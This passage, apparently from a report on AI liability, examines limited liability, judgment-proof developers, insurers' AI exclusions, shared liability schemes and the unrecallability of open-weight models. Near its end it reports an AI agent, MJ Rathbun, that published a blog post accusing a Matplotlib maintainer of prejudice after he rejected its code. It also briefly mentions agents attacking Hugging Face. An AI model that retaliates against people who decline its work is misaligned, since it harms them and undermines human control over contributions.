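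Owners can reduce the assets a victim can reach by splitting one business into several companies. Carlton owned ten taxi companies in New York, each with one or two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. One of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, who sued Carlton and all ten companies. In 1966 New York's highest court ruled that owning a thinly funded company was not enough to make Carlton pay, and said that if the insurance was too small, the legislature should raise the minimum. An AI group could train models in one subsidiary, run a chatbot in a second and keep its cash in a third. A person injured by the chatbot might have a claim only against the second.

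Courts sometimes disregard limited liability and hold a company's owners liable, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. American judges usually look for an owner who treated the company's assets as their own, for instance by mixing its money with theirs, and who used the company to commit fraud or a similar injustice. In a 1991 survey of about 1,600 American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent, but never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. English courts are stricter. Since 2013 they have pierced the veil only when someone uses a company to evade an existing legal duty. The English judges who refused to enforce the Texas asbestos judgment in 1990 also accepted that a group may arrange its companies so that future liabilities fall on only one of them.

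It is harder to move a liability into a subsidiary after the harm has occurred. In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson put its liability for claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress, as its parent had promised it up to $61.5 billion.

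Victims can sometimes hold a parent company liable without piercing the corporate veil. Under the EU's product liability directive, a parent that puts its own name on a subsidiary's chatbot can count as the manufacturer. Regulators may also treat a group as one business, as the American government accused the European Commission of doing when it fined X.

### Suing a parent company for its own carelessness

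A parent company can be liable for its own conduct, and claimants in three English lawsuits have relied on this. In the first, more than 1,800 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine owned by a Zambian subsidiary of Vedanta, a company based in Britain, had poisoned their water. Vedanta argued that it only owned shares in the subsidiary. In April 2019 the UK Supreme Court let the case continue, because a parent may owe a duty of care to its subsidiary's neighbours, depending on how far it takes over, supervises or advises on the subsidiary's work. Vedanta had published reports describing how it oversaw environmental standards across the group. It settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

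In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta sued over oil spills from pipelines that Shell's Nigerian subsidiary operated. Lower courts had dismissed the case against the parent because they doubted it had enough control over the subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that those courts had judged the evidence too early, before the claimants had seen internal documents that might show who made the decisions. The case was still heading for a full trial more than five years later.

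The third case has gone furthest. In November 2015 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Mariana in Brazil and killed 19 people. Samarco, a joint venture between the mining companies BHP and Vale, ran the dam. More than 600,000 people and organisations sued BHP in London. In November 2025 the High Court found BHP liable under Brazilian law as a polluter, which requires no proof of fault, and for carelessness. In January 2026 the judge refused BHP permission to appeal, though it could still ask the Court of Appeal. A second trial is to decide the amount of compensation.

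Only Vedanta and Okpabi are much help in predicting how English courts might treat an AI company, since the judge in BHP's case applied Brazilian law. A developer that writes one safety policy for all its subsidiaries, approves each release centrally and publishes reports on this looks much like Vedanta. Under this rule, a parent that never supervises its subsidiaries is harder to sue, which is an awkward side effect. The claims also took years to get past their opening stage, and such claims work only if the parent has money.

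### Why a firm with little to lose takes too little care

Limited liability also affects how a firm behaves before anything goes wrong. A firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such firms take too little care.

Suppose a precaution costs 2 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The average loss falls from 10 to 5, so society saves 5 by spending 2. A strictly liable firm with assets of 100 saves the same 5 and takes the precaution. A firm with assets of 10 can never lose more than 10, so the precaution cuts its average loss only from 1 to 0.5, and it will not spend 2 to save 0.5. The precaution is worthwhile for a firm only if 5 per cent of its assets is at least 2, so only firms with assets of at least 40 will take it.

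Negligence gives a poor firm a stronger incentive to take the precaution than strict liability does, because a firm that takes it owes nothing if harm occurs. The precaution is therefore worth its cost to any firm with assets of at least 20.

| Firm's assets | Average saving under strict liability | Worth spending 2? | Average saving under negligence | Worth spending 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | No | 1 | No |
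| 20 | 1 | No | 2 | Breaks even |
| 40 | 2 | Breaks even | 4 | Yes |
| 100 | 5 | Yes | 10 | Yes |

This is a problem for Weil's proposal of strict liability if some frontier developers are short of money. It matters less if Weil is right that courts rarely notice when a firm omits an important precaution, because negligence liability then gives the firm little reason to take it. Negligence liability also doesn't stop a poor firm from doing something it should not do at all. Suppose an activity earns a firm 3 but costs other people 10 on average. A careless firm with assets of 10 expects to pay only 1 in damages, so it goes ahead.

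The threshold of 40 is slightly too high because a firm heading for bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise have taken, as the economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. A firm with 38 that spends 2 on the precaution has only 36 left to lose. Its average cost is 2 plus 5 per cent of 36, or 3.8, which equals its average cost without the precaution, 10 per cent of 38. So the true threshold is 38. The correction shrinks as accidents become rarer, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and it almost disappears for a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

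Real firms respond this way. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, cites a study of Texas oil and gas producers by the economist Judson Boomhower. When Texas made producers post a bond or buy insurance against cleanup costs, about 6 per cent left the industry at once. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Water pollution then fell sharply. The largest producers, which could already have paid for cleanup, kept producing as much as before.

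### Paying Clearview's victims in shares

Clearview AI has ignored its European fines from outside Europe, but it could not ignore American courts. Lawsuits followed a newspaper exposé in January 2020, and judges combined eleven of them in Illinois. The defendants included the company's two founders and a New Mexico company that had allegedly served as its shell. The strongest claims came from residents of Illinois, whose law on facial and other biometric data sets damages at $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each reckless one. At $1,000 each, claims from 225,000 people would have equaled the company's value.

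Settlement talks with Clearview AI failed in 2022 because the victims wanted a large cash payment, according to the appeals court's opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026). The mediator, a retired judge, said that the company could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". If the victims had won at trial, the judgment might have bankrupted Clearview, leaving them and its other creditors with a small fraction of what they were owed.

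The two sides agreed instead that the victims would receive the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake, worth about $51.75 million at Clearview's January 2024 valuation of about $225 million. The victims would be paid if Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed official could also sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. If revenue were, hypothetically, $20 million a year, 17 per cent of two and a half years' revenue would be $8.5 million, far below the value of the stake.

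Payment in shares can raise more than a forced sale, because most of a young company's value lies in its future revenue. The mediator said that negotiations over the size of the victims' stake in Clearview were long and bitter. A larger stake might have scared off the investors Clearview needed to survive, and a smaller one would have paid the victims too little.

Two of the people in the database objected that the deal tied their compensation to the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy. The appeals court saw no inherent problem with payment in equity, or with a settlement that left Clearview's business unchanged. It vacated the approval in July 2026 because nobody had bargained for the people who would get the least. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the country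 one, but every representative who endorsed the deal belonged to one of the favoured groups. The judges added that if the parties reach a similar deal, the lower court must find out what the revenue option is worth.

A settlement in shares like this one leaves one gap in Shavell's terms. The owners lose 23 per cent of the company, which is a real sanction, but they keep 77 per cent of a business that continues to do what it was sued for.

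### What frontier developers could pay

The largest AI developers have far more money than Clearview. Trout considered whether AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most that one company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Trout thought that smaller developers might fail, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had to raise new money during a disaster.

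Those doubts are already out of date for Anthropic. The company was worth about $60 billion in Trout's figures, but by June 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from its October 2026 prospectus that it has $131 billion on hand, which means it could pay $20 billion from cash.

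A catastrophe could cost much more, as some disasters unrelated to AI show.

| Disaster | Estimated cost | Compared with $20bn of insurance | Compared with Anthropic's $131bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | $10bn | Half | 8 per cent |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 (cost to BP) | $65bn | 3 times | Half |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | $190bn | 9.5 times | 1.5 times |
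| Covid-19 pandemic (United States only) | $16tn | 800 times | 122 times |

Victims would also have to share the $131 billion with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company went bankrupt owing victims $100 billion and suppliers $300 billion, with all claims ranked equally, victims would receive about a third of what they were owed.

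Shavell's reasoning applies at this scale too. Suppose that extra testing would cost a developer $200 million and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. Society would save $1 billion on average. A developer that could lose only its $131 billion in cash would save $131 million on average, less than the tests cost, so it would skip them. But if the catastrophe would also destroy the rest of a company worth $965 billion, the owners would save $965 million on average and would run the tests.

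Trout similarly argues against treating judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. The basic model counts only the money a firm has now and leaves out future profits. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for customers distorts their choices more. A developer that fears losing the market to a rival may skip tests because they take time, whatever they cost. This argument is persuasive for a leading developer with a great deal to lose, but it does not cover a start-up near failure, whose owners may have few future profits to protect.

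### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Most injured people never collect compensation from the person who injured them. By some estimates Trout cites, liability insurers pay 90 per cent of the money that accident victims receive. Whether an AI firm's insurance covers the harm can therefore matter more than whether the firm is liable.

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and do not mention it, so they generally cover it by default. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Insurers are now moving to exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. By November, exclusions were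 spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked theirs, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026).

Insurers can choose whether to apply an approved exclusion at the next renewal. A few specialists are instead offering AI cover. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. These policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

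If the integrator owns €50,000 and its insurance policy covers the chatbot, the patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin can collect her €400,000. If the policy excludes AI, she can collect only €50,000 from the integrator and must look to the developer or the hospital for the rest. Losing cover might make a rich firm more careful, since it would then pay for its own mistakes, but it gives a firm with only €50,000 little reason to change because it could never lose more than that.

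Frontier developers have the same difficulty with larger sums. OpenAI had bought only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the figure was disputed. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit, so it could have to pay for some of its partners' losses.

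Anthropic states in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but existing insurance policies support this warning. They almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of an AI catastrophe.

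Insurers have a sound reason to hold back. They make money by pooling many independent accidents, so that many customers' premiums cover a few claims each year. Thousands of businesses now rely on the same few models, and one fault could injure all their customers in the same week. Insurers also cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its safety checks exist, which CSIS considers the most fundamental obstacle.

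### Do insurers make firms safer?

Insurance could solve Shavell's problem if the law required every firm in the example to insure against the full loss of 100. An insurer that could see whether a firm took the precaution would charge 10 without it and 5 with it, before adding its own costs. Even the firm with assets of 10 would then spend 2 on the precaution to save 5 on its premium. But if the insurer could not tell, it would charge every firm the same, and none would take the precaution. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and it would affect even the firm with assets of 100, which would have taken the precaution without insurance.

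So the result depends on whether insurers inspect and price well, and their record is mixed. Fire insurers founded the body that writes much of America's fire code, and car insurers funded an institute, set up in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. But the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers or rewarded customers for merely completing checklists. Insurers have also helped customers avoid liability by keeping damaging information hidden.

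Cyber insurance is the closest comparison with AI insurance, and people on both sides cite it. CSIS credits underwriters' demands with shaping how companies protected their computers while Congress debated for decades. In the same report, CSIS concludes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check whether customers met those demands. An insurer that relies on a questionnaire can prompt a company to think about security, but it cannot reward the company for answering truthfully.

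Trout thinks the type of harm explains much of the disagreement. When small, frequent accidents hurt a firm's own customers, reputation and lost sales already push the firm to be careful, and insurance may mostly weaken that pressure. Insurers can help more with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because managers tend to ignore events that probably will not happen while they are in charge. Pollution studies fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have encouraged some routine pollution, but owners of underground fuel tanks had fewer leaks where they had to buy private insurance priced by risk.

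An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry saves money if standards stay low. It might oppose a new safety test that would make its other customers look careless. Strict liability removes that incentive because the insurer pays for accidents regardless of the industry's usual practice.

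### The nuclear model

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a reactor accident in full. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy as much private insurance as they could get, which is now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together, the insurance and contributions come to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

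A single insurance pool sells the first layer. Its engineers inspect the plants and adjust each premium based on what they find. Trout would copy this for AI by requiring a handful of leading developers to insure only against catastrophes that hurt people other than their customers. One specialised insurer would sell the cover, preferably one that the developers owned together, so that each would want the others to be safe. A developer could not use an insurer it owned alone, because no outsider would then be checking its work.

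If lawmakers instead made thousands of firms buy $100 million of cover for everyday mistakes, Trout expects insurers to compete for the business, fill the policies with exclusions and inspect very little. The mandate would look stricter because it covered more firms, but it would leave out the disasters that no one can currently pay for.

The obvious objection to mandatory insurance is that it would be expensive, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to demand more than 10 per cent of the sum insured each year, or over $2 billion for $20 billion of cover. That would be about 6 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026, but twenty times the 2025 annualised revenue of Cohere, a smaller developer, which was about $100 million. A mandate could therefore protect the leading developers from competition. But so could any rule that made developers bear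 the full risk of their models, and a legislature could limit the mandate to models above a certain capability.

Trout's evidence on pricing is only partly encouraging. Insurers have done well with rare dangers they had at least thought about, such as reactor accidents. But the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the long Covid-19 lockdowns surprised them, and they raised prices sharply or stopped selling cover. An AI disaster of a kind nobody had imagined would probably have the same effect.

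A more basic criticism is that the Act caps what the industry can owe. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or twelve times the American pool. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, had unlimited liability under Japanese law and still needed a government rescue. Since an operator cannot pay an unlimited sum anyway, a cap takes less from victims than it seems to, but it removes any reason for the operator to prevent losses above it.

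For losses beyond private cover, Trout suggests that the government act as the last insurer and charge developers for it in advance. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, though mainly to keep businesses willing to use AI. If a disaster costing $1 trillion more than private cover has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the fair annual premium is $100 million. If the chance is one in 100, the premium is $10 billion. Experts could honestly disagree by that much, and developers would lobby for the lower figure. The danger is that the government would charge too little, as America's federal flood insurance did with many homeowners. In 2017 Congress had to cancel $16 billion of that program's debt.

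### Making competitors pay the rest

In 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed *shared residual liability*, inspired by the second layer of the nuclear scheme. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the others would have to cover the rest. For example, if one of four developers caused a $200 billion loss but had only $50 billion, the other three would pay $50 billion each.

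The idea is to make competitors police one another, since they understand the technology better than any regulator. If that accident had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, each of the three companies would expect to lose $500 million a year and would gain by spending up to that much to prevent it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant, partly because they knew another meltdown would damage all of them.

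AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, which nuclear operators seldom do, and they guard their methods closely. A developer would have to let rivals inspect its unreleased models, and competition authorities might object if rivals agreed to delay a release. Preventing the accident is worth $1.5 billion a year to the three developers together but only $500 million to each, so each would be tempted to leave the work to the others. The careless developer would still lose only $50 billion, and a careful one could go bankrupt over a model it had never seen. Foreign developers outside the scheme would pay nothing.

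### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe through *punitive damages*, which courts add to compensation in order to punish and deter. Courts could award them when a model causes a modest harm in a way that shows it could have caused one too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose each release of a certain type has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, of which the developer could pay $100 billion. The uncollectable $900 billion averages $900 million per release. If one in ten of these releases produces a smaller accident that reveals the danger, courts would have to award $9 billion after each such accident for the developer to expect to pay the missing $900 million per release.

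This approach needs no insurer, and it lets a court work with an accident that has actually happened. Weil would also accept compulsory insurance, but would have it pay only after the developer's own assets had run out.

The arithmetic depends on two probabilities that a jury would have to estimate. In the nearest real example, the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a court would have to decide how close the attack came to something much worse. American constitutional law also limits punitive awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If the smaller accident had caused $5 million of harm, an award of $9 billion would be 1,800 times as large. The Court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and harm from a catastrophe that never happened would be even harder to count.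 Lawmakers might avoid these limits by using a tax or a regulatory penalty instead.

Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, unless the law punished concealment more heavily than the accident itself. A $9 billion award only works against a company that has $9 billion. A start-up with $50 million would lose all of it and close, but it could not have lost more than that in the catastrophe.

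## Open-weight release: known developers, unknown users and copies that cannot be recalled

A developer rich enough to pay a $9 billion award might still be unable to stop people from using the model that caused the harm. If it has published the model's parameters, usually called *weights*, everyone who downloaded them has a complete working copy. The developer is easy to find because its name is on the download page, but the people using the copies may be impossible to find. An order against the developer does not disable or delete those copies.

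### What a developer gives up

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can keep records of each account's requests and suspend anyone it catches committing fraud. If it finds a fault, it can quickly correct the model for all its customers. A developer that publishes weights usually puts the file on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The site counts downloads, but neither its operator nor the developer can see what people do with the file. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, and anyone exploiting the fault can keep using the old one.

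*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible because people can alter the copies, host them elsewhere and pass them on without the developer's knowledge. A developer whose weights leak is in the same position, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

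| Sanction | Model on the developer's servers | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Damages or a fine | Can reach the developer's assets | Can still reach them |
| Order to correct the model | Takes effect for every user | Produces a new version that users may ignore |
| Order to withdraw the model | Ends access | Ends the developer's own downloads, while existing copies keep working |
| Order to delete the model | Can destroy every copy | Destroys only the developer's copies |
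| Ban on doing business in a country | Cuts off the service | Cuts off the developer's paid services but not the file |
| Suspension of a user | Stops that user, at least for a while | Impossible, because there is no account |
| Punishment of a user | Can rely on the developer's records | Needs evidence from somewhere else |

Sanctions in money survive release, though a court must first find the developer liable. Sanctions that depend on controlling the model mostly do not.

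### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy models as well as data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition for most users without asking them, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built from its users' photos.

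If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would still have had the model it wanted them for, because a trained model keeps working after its training data is gone. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these model-deletion orders from the first, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019, to two against data brokers in January 2025. No court had yet ruled on whether the law supports the remedy. Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that it can be grossly disproportionate, since the usual wording requires a model to be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed.

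An order like Everalbum's works when the company controls the copies. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, writes that a recall of a harmful model would probably involve the company taking the model offline, deleting it, and telling everyone who had obtained it to delete their copies. A company can notify a dozen business customers, but it has no list of the people who downloaded a public file.

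Even ordinary recalls are incomplete. Lee reports that by April 2024 about 88 per cent of the 67 million recalled Takata airbags, some of which had exploded and killed people, were off American roads. That left roughly eight million. Unlike a model, an airbag cannot be copied. If a million people had downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them deleted it on request, 10,000 people would still have it, and any of them could publish it again.

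The order would still hurt the developer, which could no longer lawfully sell services based on the model. But its competitors could keep using their copies, and the people whose data was used to train the model would gain little protection. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over its use of the newspaper's articles, has asked a court to order the destruction of models trained on them. OpenAI could delete the models on its own servers, but even if the order covered the open-weight models it released in August 2025, it could not delete other people's copies.

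### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, and the authority ordered a block on 30 January, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). The companies behind DeepSeek had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European privacy law did not apply to them. DeepSeek's website remained reachable, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, and people who had already installed the app could keep using it, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*.

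DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them. The weights stayed available for download, but this mattered little because the authority was trying to stop DeepSeek from handling Italians' data, and a person who runs the model on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. The enforcement gap was in the app and the website. If the authority had objected to something the model itself did, such as giving dangerous medical advice, the downloaded copies would have been the main problem.

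A second Italian regulator had more success. The competition and consumer authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent answers. It closed the case around the beginning of 2026 after the company, which had denied operating in Italy, promised better warnings. Those promises cover DeepSeek's own service, and nobody who builds a chatbot on the downloaded model has to show the warnings.

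### Proving that the developer should pay

Consider the pensioner who lost her savings to a caller with a cloned voice. The police cannot find the caller, but they learn that the voice came from an altered copy of an open-weight speech model whose developer is a large, solvent company. She sues the developer for negligence.

Her first difficulty is showing that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that nobody could have predicted a particular harm, and objects that the same companies readily predict benefits. This defence would be weak here because voice fraud is so common, but it would be stronger if the criminal had found a use that no one had thought of.

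The developer can also argue that the criminal broke the chain of causation, a defence called *novus actus interveniens*, or a new intervening act. Courts do not always accept it. A landlord who ignores a broken front door after several burglaries may be liable for the next one, because a lock is meant to prevent burglary. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow developers the defence only against sophisticated attempts to defeat their safeguards. That line is hard to draw for open weights, because one skilled person can alter a model and share the result with thousands of unskilled people.

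Third, the developer can say that the caller would have used another model if this one had not existed. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it with questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biological work. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If several free models are equally useful to a criminal, a victim will find it hard to show that the harm depended on the release of any one of them.

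Changes to the model are another obstacle to sanctioning its developer. American product liability law usually excuses a manufacturer when someone else has substantially changed the product, although some states still hold it liable if the change was foreseeable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also treats this as an open question.

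Licence terms do little for the pensioner. Many open-weight licences prohibit fraud, and the licence for Meta's Llama models requires users to delete the models if Meta ends their licence. These terms give the developer a claim against the caller, whom nobody can find. The licences' disclaimers do not bind the pensioner, just as the coding agent's terms did not bind the passer-by hurt by the gate.

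### European exemptions for open models

The EU's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the developer may fall outside the EU's product liability rules. The exemption is meant to protect research and volunteers. Supply counts as commercial if the software is provided for a price or in exchange for personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

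| Who supplies the model | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A student who posts it free of charge | Not liable |
| A non-profit that gives it away | Usually not liable |
| A company that charges for it | Liable if it is defective |
| A company that gives it away to attract customers for a paid service | Probably liable if it is defective |
| A company that builds the student's model into a product for sale | Liable for defects in the model, while the student is not |

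The fourth row is the most important, because the large open-weight developers are businesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that the directive applies fully when a company distributes a model as part of a commercial offering. The directive's preamble also covers goods that a business gives away, for example in a sponsorship campaign. But courts have yet to decide whether a release counts as commercial when the company sells nothing connected with the model and has only a general hope of better publicity. A model whose licence restricts how people use it may also fall outside the directive's description of open-source software, which anyone must be free to run, change and share.

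The directive's rule that a manufacturer stays responsible for software it can still update is hard to apply to a downloaded file. A victim could argue that a developer can always post a new version on the download page. The developer would answer that it cannot install that version on anyone's computer, and the preamble excuses a manufacturer when the owner of a product ignores a safety update. The rule that treats some modifiers as manufacturers does not help the pensioner, because the anonymous caller has not supplied the altered model to anyone. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, and people may still be running old copies then.

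The AI Act also places fewer duties on providers of open models. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation and give information to firms that build on their models. The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe website, lifts both duties for models with a free and open-source licence and public weights. Their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to ask permission.

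The exemption does not cover models capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of those models must test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that a developer's internal controls do not reach the people who adapt, host or redeploy its model. A provider can report the incidents it hears about, but it has no records to search for the rest.

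Few people who adapt a model use enough computing power to reach the one-third threshold and take over the developer's duties. Someone could make a model much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of that amount. They might have duties under the Act as the provider of an application built on the model, but regulators would have to find them to enforce those duties.

### Getty Images against Stability AI

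Even a developer with a known address may escape liability because it trained the model in another country. The photo agency Getty Images sued the London company Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights that was trained on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette).

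Getty then relied on a rule that lawmakers wrote to stop imports of infringing copies such as pirated books. It argued that the weights were an article that Stability AI had imported and distributed in the United Kingdom, and that making them there would have infringed its copyright (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November 2025 the High Court accepted that an article could be intangible but rejected the claim, because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point, about early versions of the model that sometimes reproduced its watermarks.

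The judge in the UK High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal on the importing question, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear it in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable in the United Kingdom for distributing weights that it trained abroad. British companies that possess a copy for business purposes could also be liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is infringing. Getty would then have many more defendants it could locate, but winning would not remove the model from private computers.

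### Services that undress people in photographs

"Nudify" websites use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman or girl, into a fake nude. They are easier to pursue than individual users because they run as businesses, with web addresses and payment systems. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 one operator had agreed to pay $100,000, and ten of the sites had shut down or become unavailable in California.

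Other operators are harder to reach. A New Jersey teenager who sued the service ClothOff in October 2025 first had to work out who ran it. Her lawyers believed that its operators were in Belarus, operating through a company in the British Virgin Islands. Also in October, Italy's data protection authority ordered that company to stop processing Italians' data. In November 2025 the British regulator Ofcom fined another company that ran a nudify site £50,000, but the offence was failing to check visitors' ages.

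San Francisco's complaint linked these services to openly released image models that people had adapted. Closing a site probably prevents a lot of harm by cutting off people who would not know how to run a model themselves. But the adapted model remains available, and a new operator can offer it at another web address.

### Anthony Rotondo

In one Australian case, the authorities did find the user. Between November 2022 and May 2023, Anthony Rotondo posted 12 fake sexual images of six people living in Australia on the website MrDeepFakes. On 5 May 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, emailed him a notice ordering him to remove two of them. He replied that he was not a resident and that the notice "means nothing to me". He then posted six more images, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice, and ignored two small fines.

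He might have remained out of reach had he not gone to Australia on holiday in October 2023. Queensland police arrested him 17 days later over other matters. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025) records that within about a week he had given investigators his login details so that they could take down the images, the first two of which had been online for almost a year. The judge accepted that the images would probably never have come down without his cooperation.

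In September 2025 the court ordered Rotondo to pay A$343,500 and the regulator's costs, the first civil penalty imposed under Australia's Online Safety Act. He had no lawyer and told the court that he had no money and could not pay. He filed no evidence of this, but the judge accepted that he was not well resourced and set the penalty below the A$400,000 to A$450,000 that the regulator wanted. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* presents the penalty as a strong message to others. Its effect on other users depends on whether they expect to be found, and Rotondo had made himself easier to find by replying to the regulator by email and then flying to Australia.

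The case also shows that an order can be effective against an image even when it would not be against a model. MrDeepFakes has since shut down. Rotondo made the pictures with a web page, and the judgment does not establish whether that page used an open-weight model. If it did, other people can still use the model.

### Agents with no known operator

An AI agent that acts on its own for days or weeks can put even more distance between a harm and the person behind it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human involved in each contribution. The agent researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers,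 so no company could simply switch it off.

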